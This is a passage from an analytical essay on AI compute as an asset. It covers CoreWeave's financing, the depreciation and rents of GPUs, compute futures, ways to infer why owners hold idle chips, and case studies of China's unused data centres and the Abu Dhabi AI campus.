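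Other AI shares fell too. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters attributed the drop to worries about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

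Tenants kept signing contracts with CoreWeave, whose signed business grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion between June and September, just before its shares collapsed. Investors evidently became less sure that these contracts would turn into profits.

Debt also makes a company's share price move by a larger percentage than investors' valuation of its assets. If a company has assets worth $100 billion and owes $50 billion, its shares are worth $50 billion. A 20% fall in the assets' value then cuts the shares' value by 40%. CoreWeave's shareholders may therefore have marked down its chips and contracts by a much smaller percentage than its share price fell.

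Interest rates suggest that investors worried more about CoreWeave itself than about its customers' contracts. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds from 2025 had an effective rate of about 10%. In November 2026 its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". But it was planning a new loan tied to customer contracts at 7–7.5%, which Dina puts at about half the rate on its junk bonds. That implies lenders wanted roughly 14–15% on debt backed by CoreWeave alone, far more than a year earlier. The planned loan's rate was hardly higher than the 7% they had charged in March on a loan backed by a good customer's contract. The 7–7.5% came from early talks, so CoreWeave may end up paying more.

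This suggests that lenders still expected the largest tenants to pay their rent but had become much more worried about companies whose profits depend on finding new tenants later. Shareholders are the most exposed to that risk because they get paid only after the lenders.

The gap in borrowing costs could change who buys chips. In the break-even example, an owner that borrows at 7% and has a tenant paying for every hour needs $1.46 an hour. An owner with no contract, 80% utilisation and a 15% cost of capital needs $2.13. If investors stay nervous, companies that planned to buy chips before finding tenants will probably be the first to drop their purchases.

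## AI chips as a store of value

A store of value is an asset, such as gold, that people hold because they expect it to keep its purchasing power, whether or not anyone uses it. If AI chips were a store of value, a fund or government with no customers to rent them could put them in a warehouse and sell them years later at little or no loss.

Several people in finance describe compute as something like a store of value. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, has called the planned market in GPU futures "a new asset class", according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. An executive at the exchange operator CME Group (2026) calls compute "the currency of the AI age". CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, calls it "the new oil of the 21st century", as Kutler (2026) reports in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*. CME would earn fees from trading in compute,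 so it has an interest in making these comparisons.

These slogans don't amount to a claim that chips store value, since people can also trade things that lose value quickly. Wayne Nelms, co-founder of Ornn, a start-up that sells data on compute prices, came closer to that claim when he told Semafor that every company is becoming a "wrapper" for the computing power it holds.

An investor can hold compute in three ways:

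- Buy chips, which pays off through rent and resale.
- Buy a claim on future compute, such as a contract for chip-hours next year. This pays off if rents rise above the agreed price.
- Buy shares in a company that owns compute, which pays off if the company's profits grow.

### What a chip returns

The return from holding a chip for a year is:

(net rent + change in resale price) / purchase price

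A chip's net rent is what tenants pay to use it minus its running costs. An unused chip earns no rent, so its return is the change in its resale price minus the cost of storing it.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and new chips give 30% more performance per dollar each year, as they have historically. After one year, the same performance costs $23,100 in new chips, so the old chip is worth at most that. After two years, it is worth at most $17,800. If the chip sits in a warehouse, its owner loses 23% in the first year. If renting it out brings in $9,000 a year after running costs, the owner earns $2,100 in the first year after subtracting the $6,900 loss in value, a 7% return on the purchase price.

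Chips may lose value faster than this. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI-generated content, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the price of a given amount of 16-bit performance falls 30% a year. This is faster than a 30% annual gain in performance per dollar, because a 30% lower price means 43% more performance per dollar. When the paper instead measures each chip at the lowest precision it supports, the price falls 41% a year. An H100 can't do the 4-bit arithmetic that newer Nvidia chips offer, so it quickly falls behind them on work for which 4-bit precision is enough.

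All of this assumes that demand keeps pace with supply. During the 2023 shortage, the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026). That 60% rise would cancel out nearly two years of improvement at 30% a year. The paper also says the shortage led to speculative hoarding, but its only reference for this is an article published in 2014, eight years before Nvidia launched the H100.

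### Three years or six

Companies that own chips have to decide how quickly to depreciate them, which means spreading their cost over the years the company expects to use them. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses over six years, or $10,000 a year over three, so the longer schedule makes profits look better at first.

The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large cloud companies were overstating their profits by depreciating chips over too many years, since Nvidia releases new ones every two or three years. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that analysts also criticised GPU cloud companies for depreciating over six years. The companies disagree about the right period. CoreWeave uses six years. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own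 to five and a half.

The table compares both schedules with what the chip would be worth under two rates of decay:

| End of year | Value if new chips give 30% more per dollar each year | Value if prices fall 41% a year | Six-year book value | Three-year book value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $23,100 | $17,700 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $10,400 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $13,700 | $6,200 | $15,000 | $0 |
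| 4 | $10,500 | $3,600 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 5 | $8,100 | $2,100 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 6 | $6,200 | $1,300 | $0 | $0 |

Much of the argument is about how fast computing gets cheaper. The six-year schedule is quite accurate at the slower rate, but the three-year schedule is more accurate at the faster one.

An old chip is also still worth running after a new model comes out, as long as its rent covers its running costs. With the previous section's assumptions of $3,000 a year in running costs and 80% utilisation, the break-even rent is about 43 cents an hour. Even if an H100's rent fell 23% every year from $2.40 an hour, it would take more than six years to reach that level. The owner might still replace the chip sooner if electricity were scarce, because a newer one would earn more from the same power supply.

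SemiAnalysis argues that rising rental prices have strengthened the case for assuming longer useful lives for chips. This is probably right for chips bought before 2024, though it depends on a shortage that may end. Even if six years is correct, both depreciation schedules write the chips down to zero, whereas a store of value is expected to hold its worth.

### Rents fell, then recovered

One-year contracts are the best guide to what an H100 earns, because contracts are far more common than hourly rentals. These are the midpoints of the price ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

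| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour |
| --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.80 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 |

The rent fell 44% in about two and a half years, then recovered roughly half of the loss in six months as chips became scarce. By April 2026 it was only a fifth below its 2023 level, an average decline of about 8% a year. If it had fallen 23% a year, it would have been about $1.40. Some of the difference is expected, because rent also pays for buildings, electricity and staff, which don't get cheaper as chips improve. But SemiAnalysis also reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

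Rents seem to have risen further over the summer. Prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, implied an H100 rent of about $1.70 an hour in March and $2.75 in August (Armani 2026, *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*). The newer B200 rented for $6.17 on 17 August, though that was 13% less than four weeks earlier.

A higher rent should raise a chip's resale price, but how much depends on how long buyers expect it to last. Suppose a chip has five years of use left and buyers want a 10% annual return. With the same running costs and utilisation as before, future rents of $1.70 make the chip worth about $33,800. These are its possible values a year later:

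| What buyers expect | Value with four years left | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent stays at $1.70 | $28,300 | −16% |
| Rent is $2.35 for one year, then $1.70 | $32,400 | −4% |
| Rent stays at $2.35 | $42,700 | +26% |

An AI chip loses value even when its rent is steady, because each year leaves it one year less to earn that rent. A rent increase as large as the one in early 2026 makes the chip appreciate only if buyers expect the shortage to last more than about a year.

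This is hard to check against actual resale prices, because used chips have no published benchmark comparable to the ones for rent. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for older Nvidia GPUs only in July 2026, according to Kutler. An investor can therefore look up an H100's rent more easily than its resale price, though the return on holding one depends on both.

### Why the price indices disagree

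In March 2026, an H100 rented for about $1.70 an hour according to Kalshi's traders, $2.35 on SemiAnalysis' one-year index and $2.80 on its composite index, though these figures measure different things.

Kalshi's contracts settle on Ornn's index of short-term rentals. Semafor reports that neither Ornn nor its competitor Silicon Data can see the private contracts of the largest companies, so both rely on data from smaller cloud companies, whose prices are more volatile. SemiAnalysis' composite mixes contract prices with advertised ones and gives more weight to the largest clouds. The composite barely moved between October and March, while the price of one-year contracts rose 38%.

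Advertised prices are a poor guide to what AI chips are worth during a shortage. Cloud companies tend to keep their on-demand prices fixed for months, so when demand rises, the number of available chips falls before the price changes. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, so their advertised price meant little.

Compute price indices can move in opposite directions. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*, wrote in July that one-year contract prices had risen about 38% in six months while advertised short-term prices had fallen about 28%. The 38% matches SemiAnalysis' figure for October to March, so Smalera may be describing that period rather than the six months before July.

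SemiAnalysis gets its contract prices by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It also brokers some rentals between AI developers and cloud companies, which lets it see prices that others can't but gives it a commercial interest in a busy market. Its prediction that rents were "more likely to continue rising than falling" therefore deserves some caution, although rents in Ornn's separate data did later rise.

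### Claims on future compute

A company that wants compute next year can sign a contract for it now. Smalera lists OpenAI's commitments of more than $300 billion to Oracle over five years and $38 billion to Amazon over seven. The buyer has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, so the contract can be an asset or a liability, depending on the rental price of compute.

Suppose a company rented 1,000 H100s for a year in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour per chip. By March, similar contracts cost $2.35, and the company had seven months left, or about 5.1 million chip-hours. If it could sublet the chips at the new rate for the remaining time, it would make a profit of $3.3 million. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters doing this. If rents had instead fallen to $1.20, the company would have been committed to paying $2.6 million more than the market rate for those hours.

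Such a contract also depends on the seller. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) describes it as a "defaultable claim on a non-storable good", meaning that the seller might fail to deliver and the buyer can't keep a supply in reserve. A seller has the most reason to leave when rents are high, which is when the buyer most needs the contract. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 is a weak claim because SpaceX can end it on 90 days' notice.

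### Futures on chip rents

In a futures contract, two parties agree now on the price of something at a later date. In August 2026, CME Group announced futures on rental prices for H100 and B200 chips, to start trading on 5 October if regulators approved them. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about one month's use of one chip, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The contracts settle in cash, based on Silicon Data's rental price indices.

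Suppose a developer will need 100 H100s for one month next spring. It buys 100 futures contracts at $2.40 an hour, which covers $175,200 of rent. If the rent rises to $3.00, the developer pays $219,000 in rent but gains $43,800 on the futures. If the rent falls to $2.00, it pays $146,000 and loses $29,200 on the futures. Its total cost is $175,200 either way, as long as its own rent moves with the index. A GPU cloud company could sell the same contracts to protect itself from falling rents.

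The contracts missed their planned launch on 5 October. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, had asked for public comments by 20 October (Baker Botts, 2026, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*). Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would not come in time for the launch. On 23 October, Duffy was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). On 29 October, the CFTC was weighing more than 100 responses while the exchanges prepared to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). CME's contracts therefore had no trading volume or market prices at the end of October.

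The CFTC has good reasons to be careful, although Duffy has complained about the length of its review when Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that companies mostly agree prices in private, that compute from different providers isn't interchangeable, and that a few large suppliers might be able to manipulate an index. For example, a cloud company that had bet on higher rents could raise its advertised prices on the day the contract settled.

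Without CME's contracts, the best evidence on future prices comes from prediction markets. In August, when a B200 rented for $6.17 an hour, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the price would end the year below $6.00 at 65%. They put the chance of a price below $3.50, a fall of about 40%, at only 5%. These odds imply a mild decline. Armani warns that prediction markets are too small for large companies to hedge in. The bets also predate the autumn fall in AI shares, and a four-month forecast is weak evidence of what a B200 will earn in its fourth or fifth year.

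### A hedge does not store compute

The developer with 100 futures contracts has protected its budget but has no chips. If the rent rises because every cloud company has sold out, the futures will pay out, but the developer won't be able to buy computing time with the money. A government worried about being cut off from foreign suppliers would have the same problem.

The futures price of a good like gold is also tied to its price today, because gold can be stored. Suppose gold costs 100 today, and borrowing the money and renting a vault for a year costs 6. If the price of gold for delivery in a year were 110, a trader could buy gold now, store it, deliver it next year and make a sure profit of 4. Traders would keep doing this until the profit disappeared. This trade is impossible with an H100-hour because computing time can't be stored, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*,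 a Chinese report on CME's plan to launch GPU compute futures. The futures price of compute is therefore mostly a forecast of its later price, plus whatever traders charge for taking the risk.

This doesn't prevent a market from working. The CFTC mentions electricity, which people also have to use roughly as it is produced, and electricity futures trade in large volumes. But an investor who buys compute futures gains only if rents turn out higher than other traders expected. If everyone expects rents to fall by 20%, the futures price will already be about 20% lower. The investor avoids the expected loss, but their savings are in cash rather than compute.

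### Shares in companies that own compute

A company's shares can keep their value even if each of its chips becomes worthless, because the company can buy new ones with its rental income. The owner in the first example earns $9,000 a year in net rent from a chip that loses $6,900 in value. If the owner spends $6,900 on new chips, the fleet is worth as much as before and $2,100 is left as profit.

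Shares in these companies have tracked the price of compute poorly. While rents were rising in early 2026, the GPU cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were trading near the low end of their recent price range, according to SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave's shares then slumped in October, though its signed business had just grown. Shares in AI hardware makers also fell. The largest memory and chip stocks were down about 50% in July, the same month that GPU rents reached a peak, according to a note to employees from the trading firm Jane Street, cited by Armani. Share prices also reflect debt, competition and the profits investors expect many years from now, and a shareholder has no right to use the company's chips.

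### Chips compared with gold and oil

| | AI chips | Gold | Crude oil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Durability | Work for years but become obsolete | Does not corrode or become obsolete | Keeps for years in suitable storage |
| Cost of storage | Small, but the owner gives up the rent | Usually well under 1% of the price a year | Often several per cent a year in rented tanks |
| Resale | Few buyers, and condition and export rules matter | Large markets with public prices | Large markets for standard grades |
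| New supply | World AI capacity grew 160% in a recent year | Mining adds less than 2% a year | Output changes by a few per cent a year |

Supply is the biggest difference between chips and gold. An investor who holds both and buys no more of either for a year keeps about 98% of their share of the world's gold, but less than 40% of their share of its AI compute. Miners can't produce much more gold when demand rises, so the price has to rise, whereas chip manufacturers respond to higher demand by building factories that add supply within a few years.

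Nvidia also has more influence over chip prices than any miner has over the price of gold. *AI Token Futures Market* puts Nvidia's market share at over 80% and argues that its pricing decisions matter more than ordinary supply and demand. Nvidia can reduce the value of older chips by cutting the price of its newest chip or releasing a better one.

Gold isn't a reliable store of value either. It lost more than 80% of its purchasing power between its peak in January 1980 and 2001. But gold's owners could wait for the price to recover, which it eventually did, whereas a GPU would be obsolete after 20 years.

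Oil is a closer match, because people buy it to use it and its price swings widely. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, told Semafor that oil and electricity are the nearest comparisons, but that compute, unlike either, tends to lose value as new chips come out.

### When chips would keep their value

If new chips keep giving 30% more performance per dollar each year, an unused chip can hold its price only if shortages raise the price of computing by 30% a year to offset this, or 3.7-fold over five years. A shortage can raise prices that much for a year, as in 2023, but high prices encourage manufacturers to expand production. Chips would also hold their value better if new ones improved more slowly. If performance per dollar grew only 5% a year, a $30,000 chip would still be worth about $23,500 after five years, provided it still worked and people still wanted it.

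Investors who stockpile AI chips would gain most if supply suddenly stopped. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so a war there could make existing chips far more valuable. Suppose a chip bought for $30,000 would be worth $23,100 after a year without a war, and four times that if a war broke out. The owner would break even on average if the chance of war were 10% a year. That is a high probability, and a government might seize the chips or forbid their sale during a war.

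Even an owner who expects a war would usually do better to rent the chips out on short leases than to store them, because a shortage raises the value of working chips as much as stored ones.

An investor also has to expect a worse shortage than other buyers do, because the purchase price already reflects the shortage those buyers expect. Someone who paid $40,000 for an H100 in 2023 was right that chips were scarce, but by October 2025 the rent on a one-year contract had fallen by more than 40%.

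## How to tell which motive dominates

A speculator, a government with an emergency reserve and a cloud company waiting for a grid connection may all own large numbers of idle chips. To tell them apart, an outsider has to work out how each would behave differently and look for signs of that behavior.

### What each motive leaves behind

The first table covers traces of the hardware and its building:

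| Motive | Utilisation | Chips and network | Site | Security spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running AI services | High, with daily peaks | Fast memory, modest links between racks | Near users, with backup power | Normal commercial |
| Training and research | High in final runs, patchy in experiments | New chips, fast network across the site | Wherever power is cheap | High, to protect model weights |
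| Buying before the need is certain | Low at first, then rising | General-purpose | Land and power secured before chips | Normal commercial |
| Government use and control | Modest and steady | Enough to run a good model, sometimes older | At home, often in a secure building | Very high for secret work |
| Deterrence and bargaining | Low if it is a crisis reserve, high if others depend on it | Very large numbers of new chips | Dispersed and defended | High, including air defence |
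| Rental income | As high as tenants allow | Whatever tenants ask for | Cheap power, quick connection | Whatever tenants ask for |
| Store of value | None needed | Popular models that resell easily | A warehouse is enough | Guards against theft |

The second covers what the owner does with the capacity:

| Motive | Contracts | Response to rising rents | Resale | Who may use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
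| Running AI services | Long leases plus short top-ups | Keeps its chips | When customers leave | Its own customers |
| Training and research | A year or more | Keeps its chips | When better chips arrive | Its own researchers |
| Buying before the need is certain | Long, with exit clauses | Sublets spare chips for short periods | When demand disappoints | The buyer first, then short-term tenants |
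| Government use and control | Long, renewed at almost any price | None | Rare | Agencies and approved local users |
| Deterrence and bargaining | Keeps the right to withdraw capacity | May hold chips back | Refuses | The armed forces, or chosen foreign clients |
| Rental income | Long, signed before the purchase | Rents out every idle chip and orders more | When resale beats the remaining rent | Anyone who pays |
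| Store of value | None | Holds or sells | The whole point | Nobody |

The most useful evidence of motive is what an owner does with idle chips when rents rise. Owners who want income rent them out as fast as possible, while those who want a crisis reserve leave them unused. SpaceX had spare capacity at Colossus 1 and leased out the whole site, so it was clearly not keeping those chips in reserve.

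Who gets priority in an emergency can also indicate the motive. Two data centres might both serve banks and hospitals in normal times, but if the lease on one lets a ministry take over the chips during a crisis, the government probably cares about control as well as rent.

Chip and network design is weaker evidence of motive, because a training cluster can also serve customers. But a site with slow links between racks was probably not built for large final training runs.

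Lax security is strong evidence against secret government work, but tight security fits several motives. A spy agency needs a secure site, and so does a developer guarding its model weights. Leicht adds that a country hoping to run foreign companies' closed models needs secure data centres, because the developers may otherwise not send their models there.

Analysts can also easily attribute evidence to the wrong party. A landlord with an offtake contract can earn full rent from a site running at 30% utilisation. The idle chips might mean that the tenant ordered too early, but they don't show why the landlord built the site.

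### Which sources to trust

Sources on AI compute vary a lot in how easily someone can get away with a false or selective claim. From most to least reliable, they are roughly:

1. Audited accounts. Directors face legal penalties for false figures, and an outside firm checks them.
2. Contracts. Courts enforce them, and they contain the exit rights and priorities that reveal motives. Companies rarely publish them in full.
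3. Workload data, meaning logs of which jobs ran on which chips. Operators choose what to release, and usually nobody audits it.
4. Satellite images and power data. Owners can't easily hide a cooling plant or a power line, but neither reveals what the chips are computing.
5. Official statements about the present. Officials may pay a price for lying, but they also have a case to make.
6. Announcements of future plans. These cost almost nothing to make or abandon.

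This ranking covers how credible a source is, which is different from how much it reveals about motive. Audited accounts, for example, are credible but may give only one total for all computing costs. Workload data would often show which motive dominates if outsiders could get it.

Epoch AI's work on Anthropic shows why researchers need more than one kind of source. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at 42% of OpenAI's, while an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic could have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its Amazon and Google chips. Epoch AI checked the memo against individual sites and estimated that one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic and a second, in Mississippi, held perhaps 200,000 more. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips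 from Amazon and many chips from Google, so a total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible.

Anthropic's share filing implies that its 2025 compute bill was about 45% of OpenAI's, which supports the earlier spending figure. The gap between the two measures is therefore probably real, and an estimate based on spending alone would have put Anthropic's capacity too low.

Announcements are the weakest evidence of motive because announced plans can far exceed what is first approved. Humain, a Saudi AI company, publicised plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The US government's first approval, in November 2025, was for the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips, about 6% of the planned total.

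A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than its place in the list suggests. SpaceX had little to gain from telling investors that it had idle capacity, so its admission is more believable than most corporate explanations.

### A site that runs at 30%

If a large data centre is using only 30% of its chips while rents are high, the owner may want rental income, may be holding chips in reserve, or may be unable to run many of them yet because construction is late.

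Bayes' rule combines how likely each explanation was beforehand (the prior) with how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true. Multiply the two for each explanation, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of 30% use at high rents | Product | Updated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
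| Rental income | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 12.5% |
| Deliberate reserve | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 25% |
| Construction delay | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 62.5% |

Chips are eight times as likely to sit idle if the owner is holding them in reserve as if it is running a working rental business. Seeing idle chips therefore changes the reserve motive from a quarter as likely as rental income to twice as likely. But the probability of a reserve is still only 25%, because a delay in finishing the building explains the idle chips even better.

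The 62.5% figure also isn't evidence of motive, because the owner of a delayed site may have wanted rent, a reserve or something else.

A later reading helps distinguish a reserve from a delay, because delays usually end. Suppose the site still runs at 30% a year later. Given the first reading, assume the chance of this is 0.1 for a rental business, 0.8 for a reserve and 0.2 for a delay. The same method now gives probabilities of about 4%, 59% and 37%, so the reserve becomes the best explanation. A second reading from the same week would have added almost no information, since whatever caused the first would have caused the second too.

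The calculation covers only the explanations the analyst lists, and in China that limitation mattered more than the exact probabilities.

### Idle data centres in China

In 2021 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to move energy-intensive computing to western provinces with plenty of wind and solar power. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, companies rushed to buy chips, and builders announced more than 500 data centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*.

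Reports of idle capacity followed. In The Star's *Tech war* (2024), Helen Fang of the bank HSBC describes idle centres, built by government-backed companies, that were too small for mainstream customers or too far from the largest cities. By 2025 local media were reporting that up to 80% of new capacity at some sites was unused, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* puts utilisation at some western centres at 20–30%. These figures describe the worst sites, so they are a poor guide to the national average.

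The 30% example doesn't fit this period well, because rents in China had collapsed. Introl reports that the monthly rent for an H100 server fell 58%, from 180,000 yuan to 75,000. An owner who badly wants tenants can easily fail to find them in such a market. If the chance of seeing a 30% site under the rental explanation rises from 0.05 to 0.3, and nothing else changes, rental income becomes the most likely explanation at 46%, followed by a delay at 38% and a reserve at 15%.

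Other evidence also counts against the idea that China was building a reserve. Investors were trying to sell centres at below-market rates, according to AIwire (2025). The central government pushed owners to fill their sites, though accounts of its 60% target differ. Sixth Tone describes it as the share of data centres in operation, and The Strategist as a minimum utilisation rate for each one. Officials also began planning a national network to sell unused capacity, according to a Reuters report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. A state that wanted idle chips for a crisis would have had little reason to push for fuller use or plan sales of spare capacity.

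Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some companies used AI data centres to qualify for cheap land or subsidised green electricity. Some sold the electricity back to the grid at a markup, while others took the loans and tax breaks and left the buildings unused. These companies would presumably not have built anything without the subsidies, so the subsidies were their motive.

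Adding subsidies as an explanation changes the result a lot. If subsidies have a prior of 20%, the other three priors shrink in proportion, and a subsidy-driven site has a 70% chance of looking idle, then the probability of subsidies is 31%, close to the 32% for rental income.

Local officials had their own reasons to build data centres, which raised a province's economic output and its leaders' standing long before anyone could tell whether the sites would find customers. Shaanxi wasn't one of the plan's chosen hubs, but it built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Xi Jinping complained about this, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

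Cheap electricity was also a weak reason to build in the west. The Strategist gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour there, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east. An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so even this gap saves only around 1,800 yuan a month, excluding cooling, or 2–3% of the server's rent at the 2025 low. A tenant could lose more than that through poor network connections or a shortage of engineers. The Strategist also cites slow response times as a problem, though most AI work can tolerate them.

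Many sites also had the wrong equipment because their owners had designed them for large training runs just as most Chinese developers were giving up on training their own models. Of 144 companies that registered language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training by 2025, according to Sixth Tone. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it can run on Huawei's, so customers can't easily move to whichever site is empty.

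The market has tightened since then, but only for advanced chips. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported in July that advanced capacity was short while some lower- and mid-tier chips sat underused. The monthly rent for an H100 server in the Beijing region rose 48%, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI算力持续短缺* (中财网, 2026). Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference that month that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

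Idle chips alongside rising rents can be evidence of hoarding only if the rents are for the same kind of chip, in a place where customers would use it. The rising rents are for H100s, but most of the idle chips are other kinds. An owner of old or incompatible chips isn't turning down 96,000 yuan a month, because nobody is offering that much for them.

Beijing has restricted new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below 50% of capacity. Since November 2025 it has also cut electricity bills by up to half for centres that use Chinese chips. The wish to replace Nvidia seems to explain this discount better than weak demand does, since centres full of foreign chips don't qualify and Chinese chips use more power for the same work. The Strategist, however, treats the discount as a sign of weak demand.

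Most of the idle capacity seems to result from failed rental businesses, subsidy hunting and local ambition. Large Chinese technology companies stockpiled Nvidia chips ahead of American export controls, but they are mostly not the owners of the idle capacity, and the chips they wanted are now scarce.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, the UAE and the United States unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, would build it, and American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved its compute for American hyperscalers and for approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

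The first large part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, according to a company statement in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

Neither government has published the share of the campus reserved for the Emirati state. The closest available figure is a reported split of the chips. According to EnterpriseAM, the UAE expected up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42. But Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first export licences covered only chips for American operators in the UAE. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements, according to the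 department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security reports that only a first batch of unknown size had arrived by July 2026.

That month the United States stopped requiring Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, to have a licence for advanced AI chips (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are also exempt, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep the exemption after that, they must become American companies or apply again. The exemption for agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors.

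Just Security calls this "near-unfettered access" and warns that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. That is fair on paper for the nine months the exemption lasts, but Nvidia could hardly deliver millions of extra chips in that time during a shortage. Washington also keeps some leverage because it can refuse to renew the exemption.

Construction is close to schedule despite the war with Iran. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would be operational by the end of the year. On 8 December, G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the buildings were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling.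 Khazna had not said that customers were using them. It was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

| Trace | Evidence by early December 2026 | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilisation | None yet, with the first buildings in commissioning | Nothing |
| Chips and network | Newest Nvidia chips, in one very large cluster | Training, services or rent |
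| Site | Nearly half the world's population within 3,200 km, but Iranian drones within range | Services or rent, and a poor place for a crisis reserve |
| Contracts | Tenant named before construction, lease terms unpublished | Rent |
| Response to rents | No running chips to rent out | Nothing |
| Security spending | Checks on customers, planned air defences | Several motives, including meeting American demands |
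| Resale | Every end user of the chips needs approval or a licence | Not a store of value |
| Who may use it | American cloud companies and approved providers | Rent or bargaining, not a national reserve |

The size of the campus also counts against national use as the main motive. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full capacity the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Its five gigawatts would run over two million GB300s. The UAE wants AI agents in half of its government sectors, services and operations by 2028, but even if that took 10,000 chips, it would use less than half a percent of the site's capacity.

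### Which motives survive for each party

Rental income is the motive that best fits the evidence for the UAE and G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export industry, although the company's plans include no revenue forecast or named overseas customers, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The war makes this motive easier to test. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment) and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. Emirati funds can invest abroad, as the Abu Dhabi fund MGX has done in a Paris data centre project. An investor who cared only about returns would slow down at home and build elsewhere, but in December Khazna was preparing the campus's next phase.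 Perhaps G42 expects the war to end soon, or has contracts it can't easily leave. Otherwise the UAE is accepting a lower return for something else, such as a domestic AI industry or closer ties with Washington.

Bargaining power is a secondary motive for the UAE, mostly as a way to stay useful to the United States. The evidence that it will become an "AI oil state" that pressures its customers is weak, since American companies will run the machines and the UAE depends on American chips. The desire for national control probably explains G42's interest in its own share of the chips, but not the campus as a whole.

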